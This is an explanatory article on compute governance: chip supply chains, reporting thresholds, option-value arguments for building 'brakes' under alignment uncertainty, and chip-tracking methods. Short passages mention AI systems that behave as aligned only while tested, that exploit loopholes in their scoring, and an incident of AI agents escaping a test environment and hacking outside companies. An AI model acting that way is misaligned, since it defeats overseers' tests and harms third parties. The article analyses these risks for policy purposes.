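# Compute governance as insurance against uncertainty about AI alignment

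## AI chips, the rules built on them, and alignment difficulty

Compute governance is the use of computing power to control artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI systems need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips made by a few companies and housed in large data centres. A government that can track those chips, or decide who gets them, has some control over what people build with them. Several governments already use this control. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train.

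Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Some strategists argue that governments should build the laws, registries and technical tools for controlling compute before anyone knows the answer, as insurance.

### Chips and training runs

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The first were graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, which researchers began using in earnest to train AI systems around 2010. The usual standard for comparison today is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, counts every other chip in "H100-equivalents". Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's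 rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at low (8-bit) precision.

The chips train neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During a training run, the chips pass a vast body of data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the outputs score better on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) measures the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, the largest run of publicly known size produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 working at its rated speed would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and a hundred thousand of them would need about a month. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

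Developers buy compute on this scale because performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Particular abilities are harder to forecast and can appear abruptly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and wiring them together. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

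Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, may take only a few dozen chips per copy. The total grows large when a product has hundreds of millions of users. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But someone can leak or steal the weights and run a single copy on machines that no regulator would notice. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot by themselves protect against the worst risks. Regulators also have to look at development, because that is when a system needs a great many chips.

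### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and talented people. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs on how easy each is to detect, to withhold from others and to quantify, and on how concentrated its supply chain is. They rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any. These ratings are their own judgments, though the reasons behind them are mostly physical.

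A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it draws as much electricity as a city and needs building permits, power lines and a great deal of cooling equipment. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. It had no right to inspect the site, and relied on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about which chips were available. But this kind of detection has gaps. When Epoch AI launched its public database, the 13 large American sites in it held only about 15% of the world's delivered AI compute. A determined builder could also go underground or use the shell of another industrial plant, and photographs of a roof can't show whether the machines beneath it train AI or host websites.

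It is simple to exclude people from compute because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms have neither feature, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall them after publication. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

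Compute is also measurable. Chips have published speeds, memory sizes and connection bandwidths, so a regulator can set numerical thresholds and later check chips against them. A researcher's talent can't be measured this way, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may control it.

The other properties are usable in large part because a few firms dominate the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates the logic, which does the arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts its share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, which RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* describes as the sole provider of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the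 high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic, and TSMC joins the two in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging and then memory held back production in 2024 and 2025, and all three memory makers have effectively sold out. A rule that binds these few firms reaches nearly every advanced AI chip outside China. Nobody can quietly set up a substitute supply chain, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

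Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

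The main qualification is China, where Huawei designs its own AI chips and has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute. Huawei increasingly uses Chinese suppliers, though a memory shortage limits its production for now. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Controls on TSMC or Nvidia would not reach even this small output, and a global scheme would need Beijing's consent to cover it.

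### Three powers and three instruments

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can give a government three powers, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and on what scale. A cloud company can contribute to this without reading its customers' files. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cluster serving users exchanges internet traffic constantly, while a cluster in the middle of a training run mostly reads data stored on site, so traffic patterns give a fair idea of what a cluster is doing. A regulator would learn much less from knowing who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the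 rest runs systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos.

Allocation means steering compute toward some people and projects and away from others. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which the American government offers compute to researchers. Allocation can also slow the whole field, as it would if a government bought up chips and released them gradually.

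Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules. One proposal would have manufacturers build chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of other chips. A buyer could still run ordinary workloads on them, but could not easily join tens of thousands together for a frontier training run. No such chip existed when the proposal appeared in 2024, and the proposals in general range from schemes already being piloted to ideas that still need basic research. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion about this healthy.

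Three instruments come up constantly in the debate.

- Chip tracking requires manufacturers, sellers and resellers to record each transfer of an AI chip, so that a government knows who holds how many. Some versions add a check on where the chip is after its sale.
- A reporting threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must notify the government of a training run, and often share the results of safety tests as well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American line at 10²⁶ until his successor revoked the order, and the European Union's is 10²⁵.
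- Know-your-customer (KYC) checks oblige a cloud provider to establish who is renting its chips, much as a bank must identify the people who open accounts. They close a gap that chip tracking leaves, because a tenant can train a large model without ever buying a chip.

### What it means for alignment to be easy or hard

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described alignment difficulty as a range of possible worlds instead of a yes-or-no question. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turned his description into a graded scale from very easy to impossible.

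Arguments about compute governance usually compress the scale into two cases. In the easy case, the ordinary effort that developers would make anyway is enough. In the hard case, alignment needs far more time than a race between developers would leave. The second definition compares a problem with a clock. Ten years of research is affordable if nobody will build dangerous systems for fifteen, and hopeless if a rival will build them in three. So a policy that slows the race can turn a hard case into a manageable one without making the technical problem any simpler. (It cannot help at the far end of the scale: if alignment is impossible, extra time is useful only for deciding not to build.)

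Nor does easy mean safe. An aligned system does what its user intends, and some users intend to make weapons or seize power.

Informed people disagree about how hard alignment is, often while looking at the same evidence. Optimists point out that current methods, in which people or other models grade a system's outputs and training reinforces the good ones, have produced systems that mostly do as users ask. They expect the methods to improve along with the models, partly because AI can help with the research. Pessimists reply that developers apply these methods where mistakes do little harm, then count on the good behaviour carrying over to higher-stakes situations. Some failures may appear only above a certain level of capability, for instance once a system can tell a test from real use.

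More testing does not easily settle how difficult alignment is. If it is fairly easy, failures are visible, so when a system finds a loophole in its scoring, someone notices and the developer closes it. If it is very hard, a system with unintended goals could behave exactly as an aligned system would for as long as it was being tested, so good results are consistent with both cases. Bad results are also ambiguous, since a pessimist takes them as a sign of what is coming and an optimist takes them as a sign that the tests work. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might resolve the ambiguity, but none is reliable enough yet.

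A government might have to choose a policy before it knows how difficult alignment is, mainly because, if the pessimists are right about capability thresholds, the decisive evidence won't appear until the dangerous system does. Most regulation penalises whoever caused a harm after it happens, which works when that party can pay for the damage. Heim and colleagues argue for acting beforehand where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

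Time is also short because AI data centres are growing quickly. The computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in the two years a legislature might take to pass a bill.

Fast growth weakens the case for hurry in one respect, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that chips from that year made up about two-thirds of it. While growth like that continues, a registry that opens a year late will soon cover most of the chips that matter. Rules written early can also become outdated. In February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released the following year, was trained with about five times that much.

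## What it means to call compute governance insurance

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the signatories' remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, granted that "maybe we never need to use it" but thought it urgent to start building.

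Defenders of compute governance often claim that the infrastructure would be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. This is a stronger claim than the natural comparison to insurance implies, because a fire policy pays out only if there is a fire.

### Insurance, options, hedges and dominant policies

Insurance trades a small, certain loss for protection against a large, uncertain one. A homeowner pays the premium every year, and in any year without a fire, they would have been better off without the policy. Whether to buy the policy depends on how likely a fire is and how much worse one ruinous loss is than many small ones.

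Compute governance protects people by averting harm, rather than by compensating them for losses as an insurance contract would. It is closer to a sprinkler system that someone has to decide to turn on.

Compute governance is partly an option, meaning a right to act later without a duty to do so. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls creating this option "building the brakes". A society with brakes could slow AI development if it got stronger evidence that safety required it. Carlsmith thinks the case for having them is quite strong, but he is much less sure that governments could use them well.

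An option is worthless to someone who would never use it and harmful to someone who uses it at the wrong time, so the holder needs a way to tell when to use it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a plan for a government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. It proposes that the project's leaders keep the option of abandoning the race and continuously assess how hard alignment is. Staff would also report dangerous capabilities well before they reach the level that triggers a halt.

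A hedge is a second bet that does well when the first does badly. RAND, an American policy research institute, gives the example of resilience to AI accidents. A country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if the early movers suffer costly disruption and it does not. Similarly, a government betting on rapid AI development would be hedging if it also built the means to slow or stop it.

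A dominant policy is at least as good as the alternative in every case and better in at least one. If a smoke alarm paid its owner a dollar a day, installing it would be a dominant policy, and nobody would need to know the chance of a fire to make that decision.

The claim that compute governance "pays off whether alignment is easy or hard" is a dominance claim. It is appealing because informed people cannot agree on how likely the hard case is, and they don't have to if the policy is dominant. But dominance is much harder to establish than the case for insurance. Insurance may lose a little in the easy case, whereas a dominant policy has to at least break even there, counting its premium and any harm it does. A single clear loss in the easy case refutes dominance but may leave the argument for insurance intact.

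### Who claims that the infrastructure is good in every case

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come close to claiming dominance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think catastrophe is likely if AI development continues as it is now. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development on demand. They think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. They add that the Off Switch would also help people who doubt the alignment problem, because it would reduce the risks from terrorism and geopolitical instability.

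Their ratings give this some support. For an off switch followed by a halt, they rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low, and the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. For a light-touch approach like today's, they rate loss of control and misuse as high, and war and lock-in as medium. The off switch is therefore rated no worse on any of the four risks. But they also list slower benefits from AI as a drawback, and those benefits matter most in the easy case. The ratings also assume that the switch is eventually used, which is a different policy from only having one.

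In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI make the fullest case for building capacity under uncertainty. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They also assume that governments will have to oversee these systems somehow and that the capacity to do so takes years to build. In the essay's web version, they conclude that optimists and pessimists "should agree on building" this capacity.

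Bullock (2026) later put the claim more modestly, calling the approach preferable to the status quo "under most worldviews". He conceded that a libertarian might see it as giving the government a new power and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it.

They recommend mostly mild measures: reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing, better hiring, and security against theft. They leave out wider emergency powers because they fear that governments would abuse them. An agency that decides who may compute can do much more damage than one that reads test results, so their argument supports a reporting threshold much better than a power to cut off chips.

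Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known doubters. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic interventions premised on AI being hard to control will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They do recommend measures that help whatever course AI takes, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they reject attempts to stop AI from spreading as brittle, because everything depends on a single chokepoint. They would distribute defences across society instead.

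This objection is strong against schemes to deny people compute but weaker against measuring who has it, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a top goal.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to restraint but doubts that it helps in every case. He guesses that risks such as biological weapons strengthen the argument for slowing down, but finds the effect on concentrated power "quite unobvious". He notes that technical knowledge seldom goes backwards during a pause, while the distribution of power can easily get worse.

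Some people think the hard case is so likely that talk of options understates the problem. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "may need" in the July statement was a weasel phrase. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

### Why irreversible harm makes it worth keeping options open

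The theory behind paying to keep a choice open comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on wilderness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town can dam a valley for a guaranteed gain of 6, or preserve it for a gain of either 0 or 10, with equal chances. If the town has to decide today, it will build the dam, because preservation is worth only 5 on average. Now suppose the town can wait a year to find out what preservation is worth, but waiting reduces its gain by 1. Half the time it will preserve the valley and get 10, and half the time it will build the dam and get 6. That averages 8, or 7 after subtracting the loss from waiting, so waiting is better than building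 today.

Economists call the value of what the town learns the quasi-option value. Here it is 2, because learning raises the average from 6 to 8. The town ends up only 1 ahead, because waiting itself loses 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net gain from waiting, which economists had measured under similar names. Waiting can be a mistake even when the town would learn something valuable, if the delay loses more than the learning gains.

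The town picks the option with the best average outcome, so the argument doesn't require a dislike of risk. It does require three conditions, set out in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002): the future benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn something before committing. The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in a straight line. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether it extends to other choices of degree, such as how much of the valley to flood. Narain and colleagues found that it holds more widely than earlier work had suggested, with exceptions they thought unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The pace of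 AI development is a choice of degree, so the theory makes caution plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

Arrow and Fisher's theory seems well suited to AI, because losing control of a powerful system could be as irreversible as anything people have done. But they assumed that the decision-maker can wait, as the town in the example can. If an AI developer waits, a rival may go ahead anyway. Compute governance is an attempt to make waiting possible.

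The condition about learning may also fail, because tests may not show whether alignment is hard or easy. A year of waiting might then reveal little about whether to go on. The year could still be worthwhile for the alignment research people did during it, but that is a separate benefit.

Irreversibility is also a reason for caution about building the infrastructure. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. If a government could never dismantle a system for monitoring compute, building it would be irreversible and its benefits uncertain, so by the same theory the government would have a reason to wait.

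### The premises

The full argument, that governments should build the infrastructure now because it pays off in both cases, rests on six premises.

1. The tools work. A government can find out who has large amounts of compute and can stop those who break the rules.
2. They help in the hard case. Someone uses them in time, and the slowdown averts a worthwhile share of the harm.
3. They help in the easy case, by limiting misuse or the concentration of power.
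4. The premium is small, counting burdens on companies and researchers as well as public money.
5. They last until someone needs them.
6. They create no danger comparable to the one they guard against.

Compute governance can be worthwhile as insurance even if it brings no benefit when alignment is easy. A moderate premium and some risk of abuse are acceptable as long as the expected payout if alignment is hard is larger. A dominance argument would also require the benefits to outweigh the premium and the risk of abuse if alignment is easy.

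The case for compute governance as insurance depends on the infrastructure being slow to build. If a government could set up a working system within months of a clear warning, it could wait until then to spend the money. Winter and Bullock think a government could not build one that quickly, because recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and drafting flexible legal powers all take years.

### An illustrative calculation

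A simple formula puts the premises together:

value = p·d·u·r·L + (1 − p)(b − h) − c

Here p is the chance that alignment is hard, and L is the loss if it is hard and nobody intervenes. In the hard case, d is durability, the chance that the infrastructure still exists and works when needed; u is the chance that someone then uses it; and r is the share of the loss that using it averts. In the easy case, b is the benefit from less misuse and less concentrated power, and h is the harm from abuse of the infrastructure. The premium, c, applies in both cases.

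Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.2, d is 0.5, u is 0.3 and r is 0.2. None of these values is very small, but their product is only 0.006. The first term is therefore 0.006L, which means the infrastructure averts 0.6% of the loss on average.

If there were no offsetting benefit in the easy case, an abuse harm of 0.0075L there would cancel this 0.006L benefit completely, because the easy case has a probability of 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.0075 = 0.006. To see how small this harm is, suppose L is human extinction and someone thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be three-quarters as bad. For that person, the whole benefit disappears if the infrastructure raises the chance of such a dictatorship in the easy case by one percentage point.

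The table compares three versions of the policy, with values in thousandths of L. The versions differ only in the premium and in what happens in the easy case; p, d, u and r are the same as above.

| Kind of policy | b − h | c | Value in the hard case | Value in the easy case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant | 3 | 1 | 29 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Insurance worth buying | 0 | 1 | 29 | −1 | 5 |
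| Insurance that breaks even | −7.5 | 0 | 30 | −7.5 | 0 |

The dominant policy is worth having at any probability p of the hard case. The policy in the middle row is worth having if p is above about 3%, and the one in the bottom row only if p is above 20%. So showing that abuse is unlikely would do more to settle the argument than refining an estimate of alignment difficulty.

The first term is a product, so it is sensitive to each factor. Halving any one factor halves the term, while raising d to 0.8, u to 0.6 and r to 0.4 would make it more than six times as large, and the same harm from abuse would then matter much less.

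Winter and Bullock offer a shorter calculation. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of improving how the most important invention in history turns out would justify the cost a thousand times over. This works only if wasted money is the worst outcome in the other 95% of cases, which is plausible for a testing agency but not for a measure that could do serious harm in those cases. A huge L makes any sum of money trivial by comparison, but not a political danger that is also huge.

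The formula overstates the value of the infrastructure because it leaves out both the risk of abuse if alignment is hard and the harm from a slowdown that turns out to have been unnecessary.

### How the insurance could fail to pay

Some farmers buy insurance that pays out when a rain gauge records a drought. Insurers like it because a gauge is cheap to read and its readings are hard to dispute. But if pests destroy the crop in a wet year, the farmer gets nothing. Compute governance has the same weakness because it measures chips and computing operations, while the danger depends on what a system can do.

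Limits on compute constrain AI capabilities less as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused, a covert project with a tenth of its compute would match its performance in a little over two years at that rate, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, since researchers need compute for their experiments, or it might speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

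Thresholds written into law are especially likely to become outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, which helps for a while. But as the threshold falls, it covers a growing number of ordinary users of compute, which raises both the premium and the scope for abuse.

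The other failure is that compute governance may collapse just when it is needed, like an insurer that goes bankrupt in the earthquake it covers. A fiercer race leaves less time for alignment research, which makes the hard case more likely. The same race gives companies and governments their strongest reasons to repeal the rules, ignore them or refuse to use them. Estimates of durability and use should therefore assume that alignment is hard. If the infrastructure had a 50% chance of surviving overall but only a 20% chance when alignment was hard, the first term in the example would fall from 0.006L to 0.0024L.

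Danger can also push developers to slow down. A week before the July statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training and that developers might have to pace progress. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company could credibly slow down alone and that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that all of them were slowing down.

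How much verification would help depends on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so knowing that a rival has stopped is no reason to stop. Carlsmith thinks AI may be different. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country may well prefer to hold back too. Chip tracking could then do a lot of good just by letting each side see that the other is holding back. It would do little to restrain a government that did not believe in the danger, and it could not show whether a rival was secretly improving its algorithms.

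## How chip tracking works

Most practical work on chip tracking so far concerns export controls, because American officials want to know whether chips sold to Malaysia or Singapore end up in China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement on AI.

### How many chips go missing

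An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and a smuggler can divert it at each sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald, who studies smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), said that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

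Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares this to the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, who explained how researchers make such estimates. American indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips in these schemes gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security then built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling.

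The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that stays hidden. Suppose the known schemes moved 50,000 chips (an invented figure). If half of smuggling stays hidden, the total is 100,000 chips, and if 90% does, it is 500,000. So the 450,000 figure could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Large-scale chip smuggling is no longer seriously disputed. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Two months earlier, police had arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade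 data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

### Registries and inspections

Sellers would report transfers to a chip registry, a list of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, has only part of this information today. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its licence applications and export filings show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not how many the customer still has.

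A registry is only as reliable as the reports that go into it. Smugglers can forge documents, and BIS has little power to inspect the books of a reseller in another country without that country's help. Nvidia and the server manufacturers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. So someone has to check the registry against the actual machines.

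In Avellar and Grunewald's inspection procedure, the company sends its inventory, a map of its server racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then visit, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, photograph them and report any discrepancies. A fairly small sample can detect a large loss. If 10% of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%.

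These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. The indictment also alleges that one conspirator posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. Attestation is a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a cryptographic signature.

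Some checks would not require a visit. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, which would be hard to do if the chips were in another country. Or staff at the data centre could carry a camera while an auditor tells them which racks to open. The auditor would have to guard against AI-generated video, for instance by asking staff to do something unexpected.

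Inspections of declared sites also reveal little about undeclared ones. In the late 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The inspectors missed the programme partly because they relied on these visits. A covert AI project would pose the same problem.

### Ping-based location verification

Satellite positioning does not work well for AI chips, since data-centre walls block the signals and an owner can fake them. Ping-based location verification instead measures how quickly a chip answers a message. It works like this:

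1. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, unique to it, and the verifier has the matching information needed to check its signatures.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.

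Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 8 ms later. If the signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within 800 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal would need at least 26 ms to get there and back, so the chip is not there. Signals travel about 50% faster by radio, which would raise the limit only to 1,200 km.

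If the answer takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But a chip in Malaysia on a congested network could also take 30 ms to answer, so the delay doesn't show which place the chip is in. The server can try again, since one fast enough answer would rule out Shenzhen. Using several landmarks works better, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine their measurements into an estimate of the chip's location.

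The method is hard to cheat because an owner cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel. Delaying or rerouting the response only makes the chip seem farther away, while a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen needs it to seem closer. If a chip never responds quickly, its owner has failed to show where it is, and BIS has a reason to send an inspector.

Owners have some room to cheat because ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit. A verifier that rejects every slow answer will accuse many honest owners, so it may tolerate some delay. A smuggler with a fast private line can then use the allowed delay to hide extra distance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate that each extra millisecond allows about 100 km of hidden fibre. They propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that its answers bypass the owner's computers and take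 a more predictable time. In their simulations, the system caught every attempt to relay answers from 300 km away, whereas ordinary 5G caught every attempt only when the smuggler was 2,000 km away. They simulated a single device on an otherwise idle network and left out parts of their design.

A smuggler who copied the chip's key could defeat this method by loading the key onto any computer in Malaysia, which would return valid signatures at the right speed while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip, which a smuggler has, might be able to extract its key. They suggest recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify the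 timings without the key.

Pings also cannot reach a chip in a shipping crate. Smugglers often divert chips in transit, so the system would show a problem only when a chip failed to come online at its destination. American authorities have sometimes dealt with this by hiding tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

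A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled, or it may have broken. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American research centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million tracked chips would stop reporting each year for innocent reasons, and a smuggler could claim that stolen chips were among them. A registry would therefore need proof of what happened to broken chips.

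The basic version of chip tracking is close to usable. Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary form on Nvidia's H100, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only system was feasible and relatively cheap. Nvidia is developing its own system, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Rajaraman and colleagues object that owners can disable or remove such software because it runs on machines they control.

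### CSET's comparison of the methods

In 2026, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most systematic comparison of tracking methods. They examined five types: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, ping-based verification, and "topology" methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

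They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about having owners send in chips, which they rate as highly effective, though they accept that embassy staff would need training to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers.

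The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

This consistency shows that the ranking doesn't depend on any one guess about costs or smuggling rates. It still depends on the model's basic assumptions, which all 10 million runs share. Because the ranking is by chips found per dollar, a system can rank higher while finding fewer chips. For example, a hypothetical $5 million system that finds 5,000 chips would rank above a $50 million system that finds 20,000, but a government worried about a large covert project might prefer the second.

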